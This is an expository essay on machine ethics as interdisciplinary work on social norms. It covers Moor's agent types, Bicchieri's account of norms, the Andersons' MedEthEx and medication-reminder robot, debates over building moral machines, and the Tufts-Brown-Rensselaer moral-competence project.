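# Machine Ethics as Joint Work: Roboticists, Philosophers, Psychologists and Social Scientists on Social Norms

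## What machine ethics is, and why social norms involve several disciplines

Machine ethics is a field of research that tries to make machines able to take ethical considerations into account when they act. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop used the phrase in a 1987 *AI Magazine* article, and philosophers and computer scientists built a field around it in the 2000s. They often call a machine that makes or acts on moral judgments an artificial moral agent, whether or not it has an inner life. A robot that shares a room with people also has to deal with social norms, the mostly unwritten expectations about who waits, who speaks and who stands where. Psychologists, sociologists and political scientists study these expectations at least as much as engineers do.

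Robot ethics, by contrast, is about how people should design, use and treat robots. Winfield, Michael and colleagues describe it as by far the larger of the two branches in *Machine Ethics*, their 2019 introduction to a journal issue on ethical AI. Whether a robot with a camera belongs in a patient's hospital room is a question of robot ethics, while how to make the robot wait at the door when a doctor is breaking bad news is a question of machine ethics. However, the philosopher James Moor, whose terms the field still uses, wrote "robot ethics" for what most others call machine ethics.

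*Machine Ethics*, a 2011 collection edited by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, uses vacuum cleaners to distinguish machines that people operate from machines that act on their own. A person steers an ordinary vacuum cleaner, but a Roomba moves around the room by itself, and if a machine of that kind gets into an ethically awkward situation, nobody is controlling it. The Andersons also describe a demonstration video of a small robot that does little more than give reminders. The robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medicine, has her show it the empty pillbox and lectures her on the importance of taking it. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing suggests that the woman knows. Later, when she has company and sends the robot away, it tells her that she doesn't love it any more. The Andersons think the robot slights her autonomy,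 probably violates her privacy and suggests an affection it cannot provide. Some of this behavior could just as easily be considered bad manners.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguished machines by where the ethical thinking takes place. An implicit ethical agent is a machine whose designers have built ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, into how it works. For example, a cash machine gives out the right amount and limits daily withdrawals, and a cockpit warning device alerts the pilot when the ground is near. The designers thought about honesty and the value of life beforehand, and neither machine contains those concepts.

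An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethically relevant information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor says that it acts from ethical principles, whereas the cash machine only acts according to them. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a plainer version from 2009, describes an implicit agent as reacting automatically to given situations and an explicit one as having general rules that it adjusts or interprets to fit the case.

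Moor's scheme also has two outer categories. Any machine whose actions have ethical consequences is an ethical impact agent, even a watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. Full ethical agents have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and normal adult humans are the standard example. Moor thought that researchers should aim for explicit agents, because full agents were too ambitious a goal, at least for the time being, and implicit agents were not ambitious enough.

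Moor allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. Anderson and Anderson report the view that a neural network that learns to behave ethically falls in a grey area between the two. In 2019, Winfield and colleagues knew of five laboratory demonstrations of ethical robots. They classed all five as implicit agents and "arguably" explicit ones, and added that the distinction was still controversial. Czyszczoń (2025) has since reassessed how useful the typology is to regulators under the European Union's AI Act. The grey area matters for social norms because a machine might follow a norm rather well without containing anything that an inspector could identify as the norm.

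### What a social norm is

A social norm, in the sense that matters here, is an instruction to do or not do something in a context, which enough members of a community follow and demand of each other. The following and the demanding correspond to two kinds of expectation in the work of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she names four conditions that are each necessary for a social norm to exist and together sufficient:

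- Contingency: enough people know of the rule and take it to apply to this type of situation.
- Empirical expectations: they expect enough others to follow it.
- Normative expectations: they believe that others think people ought to follow it.
- Conditional preference: they prefer to follow it on condition that those expectations hold.

Everyday cases show what the conditions exclude. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but this is a habit, because each person would carry on if the others stopped. Taking tea without sugar is a preference, and the drinker needs no opinion about how others take theirs. Someone who thinks it wrong to waste food holds a value, and may finish her plate even when everyone around her leaves half. A speed limit is a law, which the state sets explicitly and backs with formal penalties. Queuing in a bakery is a social norm. Most customers would rather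 be served immediately, but they stand in line because others do and because others would mind if they didn't. Few would keep queuing if everyone else started pushing ahead.

Personal values, laws and social norms often conflict within the same society. *The Rules We Live By* gives the example of a society in which many people personally condemn corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. No one could predict from a citizen's values or from the law whether he will pay a bribe.

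Moral norms are harder to separate from social ones, and Bicchieri (2014) concedes in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that a sharp line between them is debatable. Her test is whether allegiance to the norm depends on what others do. People can reasonably excuse not paying their dues by saying that nobody else pays, but what others do is no excuse for an atrocity.

She also uses game theory to explain why the expectations matter so much. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's ranking of the four outcomes, before and after the community has a norm of cooperation.

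| Outcome | Without the norm | With the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | second best | best |
| She defects, the other cooperates | best | third |
| She cooperates, the other defects | worst | worst |
| Both defect | third | second best |

Without the norm, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get their third-best outcome. With the norm, sanctions remove the advantage of defecting against a cooperator, so each player's best move is to do what the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each player expects of the other. Breaking the norm also harms those who followed it, which is partly why they object.

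A robot would have difficulty learning norms by watching, because expectations are invisible and many norms are prohibitions. Where people obey a rule against staring at strangers, there is no staring to see, and their behaviour alone doesn't show whether they are following a rule or just don't care to stare. *The Rules We Live By* retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and put them under an obligation. A camera would have recorded hardly any returned favours, although the Ik worked at night because of the norm of returning favours.

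### A crying visitor in the corridor

A delivery robot carrying medicines along a hospital ward might find a visitor crying in the middle of the corridor and have no room to pass. The robot could wait, ask her to move, look for another route or call a nurse.

Somebody has to find out what people on that ward expect. This is work for psychologists, who would run surveys and experiments, and for sociologists, who might spend a few weeks watching how porters and relatives get past each other. How they put the question matters a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), in its 2023 revision, separates what a person thinks people ought to do from what she believes others think they ought to do, and notes that often only the latter affects behaviour. The two can be far apart. In a study from 1972, every landlord in the sample was willing to rent to an unmarried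 couple, and the same landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. The nurses on the ward might likewise all be content for the robot to wait, each supposing that her colleagues would be annoyed. A survey about private opinions would miss the norm they actually live under. A survey about the opinions of others would find the norm, and with it a mistake that the nurses make about one another. (Psychologists and roboticists have since treated both sides as matters of degree: how many people follow a norm, and how strongly they demand it.)

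What people expect also depends on how they interpret the situation. On Bicchieri's account, people compare a new situation with ones they remember, categorize it, and apply the norms of that category, usually without deliberating. If they see the scene in the corridor as traffic, the woman is an obstruction, but if they see it as grief, she is someone to leave alone or comfort. Psychologists study how people categorize such scenes and, with help from neuroscience, how they judge the result. Barrett's encyclopedia entry *Morality* (2026) describes experiments that vary a person's intention and the outcome of the act separately to see which counts for more. The answer appears to differ between contexts and between people. Some theorists hold that fast, emotional processes produce some moral judgments and slow reflection produces others. Experiments with robots are still needed to learn how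 a visitor in tears will judge a machine that hums behind her.

Even if a survey clearly shows that everyone on this ward expects trolleys to have right of way and relatives to pull themselves together, it is still an open question whether the robot should act accordingly. Bicchieri warns of an ingrained tendency to treat what is as what ought to be, and says that the rights and duties people feel in such cases have no deeper foundation than long habit. Her hardest example is honour killing, in which relatives murder a woman to restore the family's standing. It has all the parts of a social norm: mutual expectations, status for those who comply, and ridicule and ostracism for those who don't. A method that only records expectations therefore can't distinguish honour killing from a harmless norm such as queuing.

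Moral philosophers routinely argue about which expectations deserve respect, and they approach the question in different ways. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would want to know how urgent the medicine is. A deontologist, who judges acts by duties, would ask what the hospital owes both the visitor and the patient at the end of the corridor. A care ethicist would look at the relationship between the hospital and a grieving family. All three might agree that the robot should wait thirty seconds, but they would probably disagree about whether it should wait ten minutes.

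The people on the ward will also disagree. Nurses want the medicines on time, relatives want some peace, and the patient wants the painkiller. Political science can help because its theorists study who may decide for others and by what procedure. Choosing well isn't enough to justify deciding for someone else. Moor points out that a robot might be perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, and she could still justifiably want to choose for herself. If the matter is left open, a programmer who sets the waiting time at ten seconds because the field needed a number settles it for everyone. Anderson and Anderson quote a warning from Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering that ethical issues should not be left to programmers by default.

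A programmer then has to translate "distressed", "in the way" and "urgent" into things that sensors can detect and software can compare, such as a posture, a sound, a distance from the wall or the minutes past the due time. Winfield and colleagues note that accurate perception of risk and context is difficult even in controlled surroundings, and that details such as a person's frailty or the presence of a nurse change the context. This difficulty also limits which rules from the other disciplines the robot can use. If it cannot tell crying from laughing, a rule about crying visitors is useless, and the ward may need a cruder one, such as waiting for anybody who is standing still and then calling a nurse.

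### The case for collaboration

Put generally, the argument for bringing the disciplines together has four premises.

1. Social norms are facts about communities: what their members do, and what they expect and demand of one another.
2. Such facts do not settle what anyone ought to do.
3. Where people disagree about what a machine ought to do, they need a legitimate procedure for settling it.
4. A machine can act on a norm only if it has an exact specification.

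Establishing the facts in premise 1 requires the methods of social science. Premise 2 raises a question for moral philosophers, premise 3 raises one for political theorists, and premise 4 involves work for computer scientists. Hardly anyone is trained in all of these fields, so the work needs people from several of them. However, each of these premises has critics.

The disagreement about premise 1 is mostly over which facts matter. The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that people absorb norms in childhood until the norms become part of their own motives, so that what others do makes no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence against him, namely that norms can change quickly and that people's own convictions often fail to predict what they do. Other theorists focus on group identity, fear of punishment or, like the philosopher Geoffrey Brennan and his co-authors,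 the way norms make people accountable to each other. The choice of theory would change the interviews on the ward, since a follower of Parsons would ask the nurses about their own convictions and a follower of Bicchieri would ask what they believe about their colleagues.

Premise 2 seems safe to most philosophers but less so to people in other fields. Barrett contrasts moral realists, who think a whole community can be wrong about right and wrong, with followers of the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who think morality is whatever people agree on. For a Durkheimian, the survey on the ward nearly settles what is moral. But someone must still decide whose agreement counts (the ward's, the hospital's or the country's), and a survey of any one of these groups can't answer that.

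On premise 3, Anderson and Anderson propose instead that AI researchers should defer to ethicists, and that nobody should build machines that function autonomously where ethicists disagree. This replaces the procedure with expert judgment. The proposal seems sensible for decisions about medical treatment. It is less convincing for corridor etiquette, since ethicists have no special authority over how a ward treats its visitors, and a ban wherever they disagree would keep many robots out of use.

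Technology has cast more doubt on premise 4 than on the others. Anderson and Anderson treat it as nearly a given, because programming a machine leaves no room for vagueness, and they expect ethics to benefit from having to be precise. Moor was less sure that ethics has to take the form of an algorithm. He argued that even if no algorithm gives the right answer in every situation, people still manage to act ethically by some procedure, and a robot could have a similar one, perhaps through the training of a neural network. Such a network consists of exact numbers, but nobody has written the norm down in it, so the premise may be true of the network but not of the norm. Large language models, AI systems that learn to produce and interpret language from large amounts of text, are the obvious test case.

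The premises also don't establish the need for collaboration by themselves. They show that the task needs several kinds of knowledge, but an engineer can get some of that by reading. Collaboration is needed only if expertise is also hard to convey in writing and specialists have to be present when a project team makes its choices. Those assumptions about how research works could be false for some projects.

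It also matters how the specialists work together. In multidisciplinary work, they work side by side. A sociologist delivers a report on the ward, a philosopher writes a memorandum, and a programmer uses whatever fits. In interdisciplinary work, they integrate their methods. The sociologist rewrites her questions because the robot cannot distinguish grief from pain, the philosopher restates a principle in terms of things the robot can detect, and the programmer adds a category that only the fieldwork revealed. Anderson and Anderson call for interdisciplinary work when they say that ethicists and AI specialists must forge a common language and respect each other's expertise.

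Some research on norms already combines disciplines. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews essay on Bicchieri's later book, *Norms in the Wild*, credits her with joining philosophy and social science to great advantage. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity* lists psychology, biology, social neuroscience, sociology, experimental philosophy and economics among the fields that study norms. It doesn't list political theory or traditional, non-experimental moral philosophy. The omission is reasonable for an entry on the empirical study of norms, but a team recruited from the list would have nobody to take up premises 2 and 3. Even a team with all the right members can fail if one discipline's standards and aims take over the project, a problem known as disciplinary capture.

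## The first partnerships of philosophers and programmers, 2004 to 2012

Machine ethics began alongside another movement, roboethics. The engineer Gianmarco Veruggio coined that word and started a series of meetings on the subject, the first in Sanremo, Italy, in January 2004. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui found three positions in the two days of debate. Some participants saw robotics as purely technical and disclaimed any ethical responsibility. Others cared about near-term questions, such as whether robots would comply with existing conventions, and a third group cared about long-term ones, such as the digital divide.

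Veruggio and his co-author Fiorella Operto wanted an applied ethics for the people who design, manufacture and use robots, and reported that roboticists were developing one with scholars from the humanities. Capurro (2011) observed in *The Quest for Roboethics* that debates sometimes confuse this project with machine ethics. He thought the everyday questions about how people and robots interact were less ambitious in theory than creating moral machines, but more important in practice.

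In autumn 2005, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on machine ethics. AAAI lists three chairs: the Andersons, a married couple, and the computer scientist Chris Armen. The participants came from computer science and philosophy. The AAAI (2005) report contains nineteen papers on subjects such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, utilitarian robots, logics of obligation and the legal status of machines.

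A researcher whose paper the organisers had rejected complained in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that everyone who discussed implementation did so in terms of logic, except Marcello Guarini, who trained a neural network on examples. The complaint was a little unfair, since Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki had proposed using statistics, and the Andersons' first program used arithmetic.

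### What each side had to give up

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), the Andersons and Armen gave three reasons for their project. They wanted to prevent harm by increasingly autonomous machines, to make ethical theory more precise, and to solve a particular problem about conflicting duties. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* describes the third as a major reason the team's ethicist became interested, because she thought a computer might help with a philosophical problem of her own.

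In this project, the common language that Anderson and Anderson later called for was mostly a scale of whole numbers. The philosopher scored each patient's refusal on a few duties and committed to one verdict per case, so she could no longer answer "it depends". The programmers could not judge for themselves which answers were correct, and they had to give up the ethical theory that was easiest to program.

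That theory was hedonistic act utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone equally. Users of the team's program JEREMY, named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, enter how pleasant each action would be for each person affected, from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and how likely that effect is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the products. For example, an action that is very likely to please one person somewhat and somewhat likely to displease another greatly scores 1 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.2, which is lower than the score for doing nothing.

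JEREMY worked as intended, but most ethicists think that its theory gives wrong answers. For example, it can permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. The team therefore turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 listed seven prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, returning favours and not causing harm. People should normally fulfil such a duty, but a stronger one can override it. Ross left people to judge by intuition which duty is stronger in a given case. The team objected that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, and it is also of little use to a programmer.

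The philosopher Colin Allen described the same difficulty from his own experience in an interview from this period, *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*. He said that bringing the two cultures together is quite a challenge, because engineers tend to prefer well-defined problems and philosophers like controversial ones. Allen had taken several postgraduate courses in computer science but was not an ethicist, so when a journal invited him to write on the subject, he first asked a colleague who was.

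### MedEthEx, step by step

With MedEthEx, the team tried to replace intuition with a decision procedure. The program advises on one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and the health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The team chose medicine partly because biomedical ethicists agree with each other more often than ethicists in other applied fields, and partly because health workers usually have the information the program needs.

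The dilemma involves three duties: nonmaleficence (preventing harm), beneficence (improving the patient's life) and respect for autonomy (letting the patient decide). A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear. The general scale runs from −2 for a serious violation of a duty to +2 for maximal satisfaction, but the team used only three values for autonomy. They gave −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a decision that is not fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is.

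The procedure for training the program is as follows:

1. The ethicist picks a case on which ethicists agree and scores both actions on every duty.
2. She enters which action is right.
3. The program stores the case as a positive example, and stores the same case with the two actions swapped as a negative one.
4. The program searches for the least specific rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. The technique is called inductive logic programming.
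5. The team tests the rules on further cases, and a case that contradicts them forces a revision.

This back-and-forth between cases and principles follows the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. MedEthEx learned from four cases. In the table, the three numbers stand for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, and the last column shows the right action's score minus the other action's score.

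| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Right action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-standing religious grounds | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| A drug that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
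| Safe surgery on a large facial growth, apparently because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

Anderson and colleagues considered it too crude to give each duty a fixed weight and add up the weighted scores. Algebra on the scores in the table confirms this. Let n, b and a be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The chemotherapy verdict requires 2n + 2b to be greater than 2a, so n + b must exceed a. The antibiotic verdict requires 3a to be greater than 4n + 4b, so n + b must be less than three quarters of a. No weights satisfy both conditions if a is positive.

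The program found a set of alternatives instead. If n, b and a now stand for one action's lead over the other on each duty, that action is preferable when at least one of these lines is true:

- a is at least 3.
- n is at least −1, b is at least −3 and a is at least −1.
- n is at least 1 and a is at least −2.
- b is at least 3 and a is at least −2.

A new patient might refuse the life-saving antibiotic because a neighbour has wrongly told her that it is poisonous. Trying again scores +2, +2 and −1, as it did for the religious patient. Accepting scores −2, −2 and +1, because her decision rests on false information. Trying again therefore leads by 4 on the first two scales and trails by 2 on autonomy. The program recommends that the doctor try again, because the lead on nonmaleficence is at least 1 and the deficit on autonomy is no greater than 2. Accepting trails by 4 on the first two scales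 and leads by 2 on autonomy, which satisfies none of the lines. The infection, the drug and the danger are the same as in the religious patient's case, and the advice differs because of a single point on the autonomy scale.

Under this rule, the health worker should challenge a refusal if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. The team took this as support for Ross's view that harm weighs more than lost benefit. They also stressed that four training cases were enough to cover all eighteen possible cases, which combine three levels of harm, three levels of benefit, and a decision that is either fully autonomous or not. The health worker should accept the refusal in all nine fully autonomous cases and challenge it in seven of the other nine.

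The result is neat but small. It covers only eighteen verdicts, and the right answers came from a standard book on surrogate decisions and from the project's own ethicist. The program also leaves the hardest judgment to people. It converts a health worker's answers into scores, but a person still has to distinguish a settled religious conviction from a passing fear. The team acknowledged this and gave it as one reason for starting with a program that only gives advice. People could supply the data and would also make the final decision.

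### The medication-reminder robot

The Andersons then put a similar principle into an autonomous robot, which they describe in *Robot Be Good*, an article in Scientific American. The robot, Nao, is a small humanoid made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. It can find a patient, walk up to her, bring her medicine, talk to her and e-mail an overseer, normally a doctor. As far as the Andersons knew, it was the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions.

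The overseer enters the time the medicine is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to occur, and the greatest good expected from the medicine and how long that good would take to be lost. The robot uses these to calculate how far each available action satisfies or violates the three duties, and these levels change over time. If a dose is due at noon and missing it could do serious harm by evening, the case for reminding the patient gets stronger during the afternoon. The robot reminds her once its principle ranks reminding above not reminding. It sends the e-mail only when she could be harmed or could lose considerable benefit.

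This design avoids some of the faults that the Andersons found in the demonstration robot with the pillbox. A patient who skips a vitamin tablet that would help her only slightly can expect the robot to leave her alone, because nothing outweighs her autonomy. However, the scores don't cover how to remind someone. Most people would mind a reminder in front of guests more than one in private, and some would rather hear it from a machine than from a daughter. The principle treats all these reminders alike, and the Andersons don't report a trial with patients that could have revealed the differences.

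They also imagined a fuller version, EthEl, which would do rounds in an assisted-living facility. It offers drinks and carries messages. When a distressed resident asks for a nurse, its duty to prevent harm overrides its duty to do good, and it goes to find one. When its batteries run low and nobody needs anything, it returns to the charger to fulfill a duty to itself.

From 2012 the Andersons generalised the method in a system named GenEth. The project's website, Machine Ethics, lists four steps: establish cases on which people generally agree, determine from them which features matter ethically and which duties correspond to those features, derive a principle that balances the duties, and install the principle in a machine. For MedEthEx, the team had taken the duties from a textbook of biomedical ethics before training began. The important change in the later method is that the duties come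 out of the discussion of cases, so that a domain without a textbook could get its own list.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid machines

Allen and Wendell Wallach, who wrote *Moral Machines*, looked at the field more broadly and classified its methods. In *Artificial morality* (2005), written with Iva Smit, they had described the aim as designing artificial agents "to act as if they are moral agents". Their classification has lasted well, and the researchers who later surveyed 50 implementations credited them with the first high-level one.

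In a top-down approach, designers give the machine an ethical theory or a set of rules to apply. As Allen points out, this makes the machine's ethical commitments explicit, and the designers can use the rules to explain what it did. But rules specific enough to apply unambiguously in all circumstances are hard to write. Some theories also require more information than anyone could collect. A strict utilitarian machine would have to trace the consequences of every option, a problem Allen and Wallach called a computational black hole.

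In a bottom-up approach, the machine acquires its responses by learning or simulated evolution. It can then cope with new situations on limited information, but when the system is complex, people often can't tell why it acted as it did. Guarini's network is an example of this approach, though he argued that principles still seem to play an important part when an agent revises its ethical beliefs.

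MedEthEx fits neither description well, because it takes its duties from theory and their ranking from cases. The hybrid Allen and Wallach had in mind was more ambitious. A trained layer of quick reactions would handle immediate situations, and a slower process would later compare the outcome with principles. If this check showed that the machine had harmed someone or violated a right, the system would retrain its reactions or change the principles. Allen compares this to Aristotle's ethics, in which good conduct depends on trained dispositions, and admits that it may be where the whole project becomes science fiction.

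Allen's example of why rules fail is borrowing a tool in a workshop. A robot can't just follow a rule against borrowing tools without asking, because borrowing one without asking is sometimes acceptable and perhaps even obligatory. That depends on whose tool it is, how urgent the job is and what people in that workshop are used to. Allen thinks bottom-up learning suits such decisions best. He suggests that a robot could learn from people's reactions and reconsider an action that makes someone angry or sad, although it shouldn't simply do whatever pleases people. Such reactions could be good evidence about norms, because people often reveal an expectation only when somebody breaks it.

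Allen is also one of the few people in this period to bring up local norms directly. He says robots will have to handle both long relationships, in which people build trust gradually, and dealings with strangers that depend on "local social norms". They have to be helpful to others, "but not foolishly so". A robot moved from one hospital to another would therefore have to learn what people expect at the new one.

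### How little of the work concerned local norms

Very few researchers tried to build such systems. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, wrote of articles, workshops and "a few experiments". Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* likewise describes the work up to then as largely philosophical reflection with a few experiments. None of the nineteen titles from the 2005 symposium mentions norms, customs or manners. In the introduction to their 2011 collection, Anderson and Anderson listed five contributors under psychological and sociological approaches, out of several times that number in the book.

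Rzepka and Araki came closest to studying social norms. They proposed "democracy-dependent algorithms", which would search the web for what people had considered acceptable and analyze the results statistically to answer new questions. They used ordinary people's opinions as data when most of their colleagues asked ethicists. But the web of 2005 was a poor guide to what people accepted in any particular ward or workshop, and a count of opinions doesn't show what people believe others expect of them.

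The Andersons' own method tends to filter out local norms, because it starts from cases on which ethicists agree, and the right answer to a question of etiquette varies from place to place. An ethicist asked whether a robot should interrupt a conversation to deliver a message would want to know where the conversation is taking place. If the answer is yes in one office and no in another, and the scores are otherwise identical, the learning program receives the same case as both a positive and a negative example, and no rule can cover one and exclude the other. The remedy is to add a feature that records the office, or whatever it is about the office that matters. GenEth could in principle include such a feature, but someone would have to find out what it is.

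Susan Leigh Anderson's philosophical convictions also played a part. She rejects ethical relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on the society, and points to the many issues on which people agree. A relativist's machine would compute what most people around it consider correct. That would be monstrous where the majority approves of honour killing, but close to sensible design when the question is who speaks first in a meeting.

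The Andersons' Scientific American article came close to the subject of social norms in its example of a television remote. Two residents want to watch different programmes at the same time, and an imagined robot gives the remote to one of them, explaining that this is fair because the other watched her favourite show the day before. Residents in many dayrooms probably do take turns, but in others the remote may belong to whoever sat down first, or to the oldest resident. A robot that enforced turns there would annoy everyone, including the person it favoured.

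Roboethicists paid more attention to culture. In 2006, papers in one journal issue on ethics and robotics used Japanese comics and *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, to explain why robots are popular in Japan. Capurro called for an intercultural roboethics that would study how different societies see robots. But this research was about people's attitudes to robots, and neither he nor the other authors turned it into anything that a robot could use to behave differently in Japan and in Italy.

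### The dispute over whether to build moral machines

The founders later gave further reasons for their work. In Scientific American the Andersons warned that people might reject autonomous robots altogether if they suspected them of unethical behaviour, which could threaten the future of AI. They also thought that a properly trained machine might behave better than many humans because it could be impartial. Allen's reason was that machines were already approving credit card transactions, allocating hospital resources and guarding borders, and most of those that made harmful decisions could not take the harm into account.

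Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined six such reasons in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) and found none of them good enough:

- Moral machines are inevitable.
- They prevent harm.
- The public will not trust robots without them.
- They can prevent people from using robots immorally.
- They reason better about morality than humans do.
- Building them improves our understanding of human morality.

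Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. The reminder robot is in a morally charged situation, but that alone is no reason for it to weigh autonomy against harm. A doctor who can estimate the greatest possible harm and the hours until it occurs could instead enter how many reminders to give and when to send the e-mail. The Andersons' best answer is that designers can't anticipate everything. This argument is weak for a robot with one task and a few options, but somewhat stronger for a robot like EthEl, which would have to choose between a thirsty resident and a distressed one.

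Some of the other reasons are weaker. The claim that machines reason better than people rests partly on programs like JEREMY, which do arithmetic more reliably than humans but apply a theory that most ethicists reject. The hope of learning about morality is more plausible, and the MedEthEx principle is at least some evidence for it. However, this is a reason to do research, which doesn't require selling robots.

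Van Wynsberghe and Robbins put the burden of proof on machine ethicists and proposed a moratorium on commercialising robots said to have ethical reasoning skills, though academics could keep studying the question. The Andersons had already said that machines should not act autonomously where ethicists disagree, so the two sides were closer than the tone of their dispute suggests.

Several machine ethicists, including both Andersons and the roboticist Alan Winfield, published a joint reply in 2019, *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, with Adam Poulsen as first author. Each of them went through the six reasons separately, and they didn't all hold the same ones. They did agree that the scientific study of artificial moral agents has considerable value. This is a rather modest defence, because a supporter of the moratorium could accept it.

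In *Making Moral Machines* (2021), Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan concluded that there are, on balance, strong reasons to continue developing moral machines responsibly. They wanted the debate to move on from machines in general to which machines to develop, in which contexts and for what purposes.

On those terms, machine ethicists can make a better case with social norms than with most of the examples they used. Safety engineering alone wouldn't stop a delivery robot from cutting into a queue, because that injures no one. Its manufacturer can't list in advance the expectations of every ward that might buy one, so the robot needs some way to learn them after it arrives. But a hospital can let a robot learn where to stand without letting it decide when to overrule a patient, which is the kind of decision van Wynsberghe and Robbins had most reason to worry about.

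## Psychologists and roboticists define norm competence, 2013 to 2020

The Andersons and their colleagues started from ethical theory and asked which principle a machine should apply. In 2014, the US Office of Naval Research began to fund a larger group that wanted first to find out what human moral competence consists of, and then to decide which parts of it a robot needs. Tucker (2014) put the grant at $7.5 million over five years, for researchers at Tufts, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Brown, Yale and Georgetown.

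### A roboticist, a psychologist and a logician

Matthias Scheutz, who directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts, led the project with the psychologist Bertram Malle of Brown and the logician Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014) also lists Mei Si, an expert in modelling emotions, and two consultants, the legal scholar John Mikhail and the experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe. It lists no sociologist or political theorist. Scheutz described moral competence, roughly, as the ability to learn, reason with, act upon and talk about the laws and conventions on which people tend to agree. This description leaves out the laws and conventions that people dispute.

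In an interview with Brown University, Malle said his laboratory would first study how people acquire norms, judge violations and talk about them. Computer scientists would then try to build similar mechanisms into software. Finally, Malle's group would show people the prototype and ask whether they found its judgments trustworthy and its explanations convincing, and whether they would leave a loved one in its care. The Andersons, by contrast, had an ethicist supply the right answers but reported no trial with patients.

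Malle expected moral reasoning to involve a network of processes for perception, learning, decision and communication. He would not promise an algorithm for it, and he thought it a grave mistake to look for a single moral module in a brain or a robot.

Bringsjord's part was closest to earlier machine ethics. He wanted to express moral reasoning in formal logic. In his example, a robot medic has orders to take urgently needed medicine to a field hospital and meets a Marine with a broken thigh bone on the way. If the robot stops, it finds that he may bleed to death unless it applies traction, which would cause him intense pain. Nobody can write a rule in advance for every such encounter, so Bringsjord planned for the robot to run a very quick ethical check on every decision and deliberate more slowly whenever the check found a possible problem. According to the Tufts HRI Lab, the robot would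 also produce arguments to justify its decisions to people.

Bringsjord's RAIR Lab demonstrated part of this in a simulation. A robot with an obligation to give health packs to injured soldiers finds two soldiers and only one pack. It recognises the dilemma and looks for a creative way out, such as dividing the pack. If it finds none, it chooses one soldier anyway, so that it doesn't freeze and help neither. The same order of steps is useful when everyday norms conflict, where there is often a polite way to follow both.

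The Navy was interested in machines that act with less supervision. According to Naval Technology, Paul Bello, the official in charge of the grant, said that unmanned systems were "dumb" compared with people but that automation was advancing faster. Many of the project's examples therefore come from battlefields and disasters. Malle also had a more everyday reason for the work. He thought a robot looking after somebody's ailing mother should know the basic norms of politeness and respect. When his group studied norms in detail, it used pictures of libraries, boardrooms and jogging paths.

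### Five components of moral competence

Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, proposed four components and counted moral language as part of the norm system. A year later, Malle and Scheutz gave the vocabulary a place of its own, which made five:

- a system of norms, which the agent applies in the right contexts and keeps up to date
- a moral vocabulary, with words for norms, for violations, and for responses such as blaming, excusing and forgiving
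- moral cognition and affect, meaning the ability to notice a violation and judge the person who committed it
- moral decision making and action
- moral communication, which includes criticising others and explaining oneself

Norms and vocabulary come first because the other three depend on them. But knowing the norms isn't enough, as one of their examples shows. Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying, and about 75% of people judge that she did so intentionally. If they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, the remaining doubt disappears. If they learn that she forgot to take it off before leaving the fitting room, they conclude it was an accident. A robot guard that perfectly understood the norm against taking goods would still treat the two cases alike unless it could also work out what Sharon knew and wanted.

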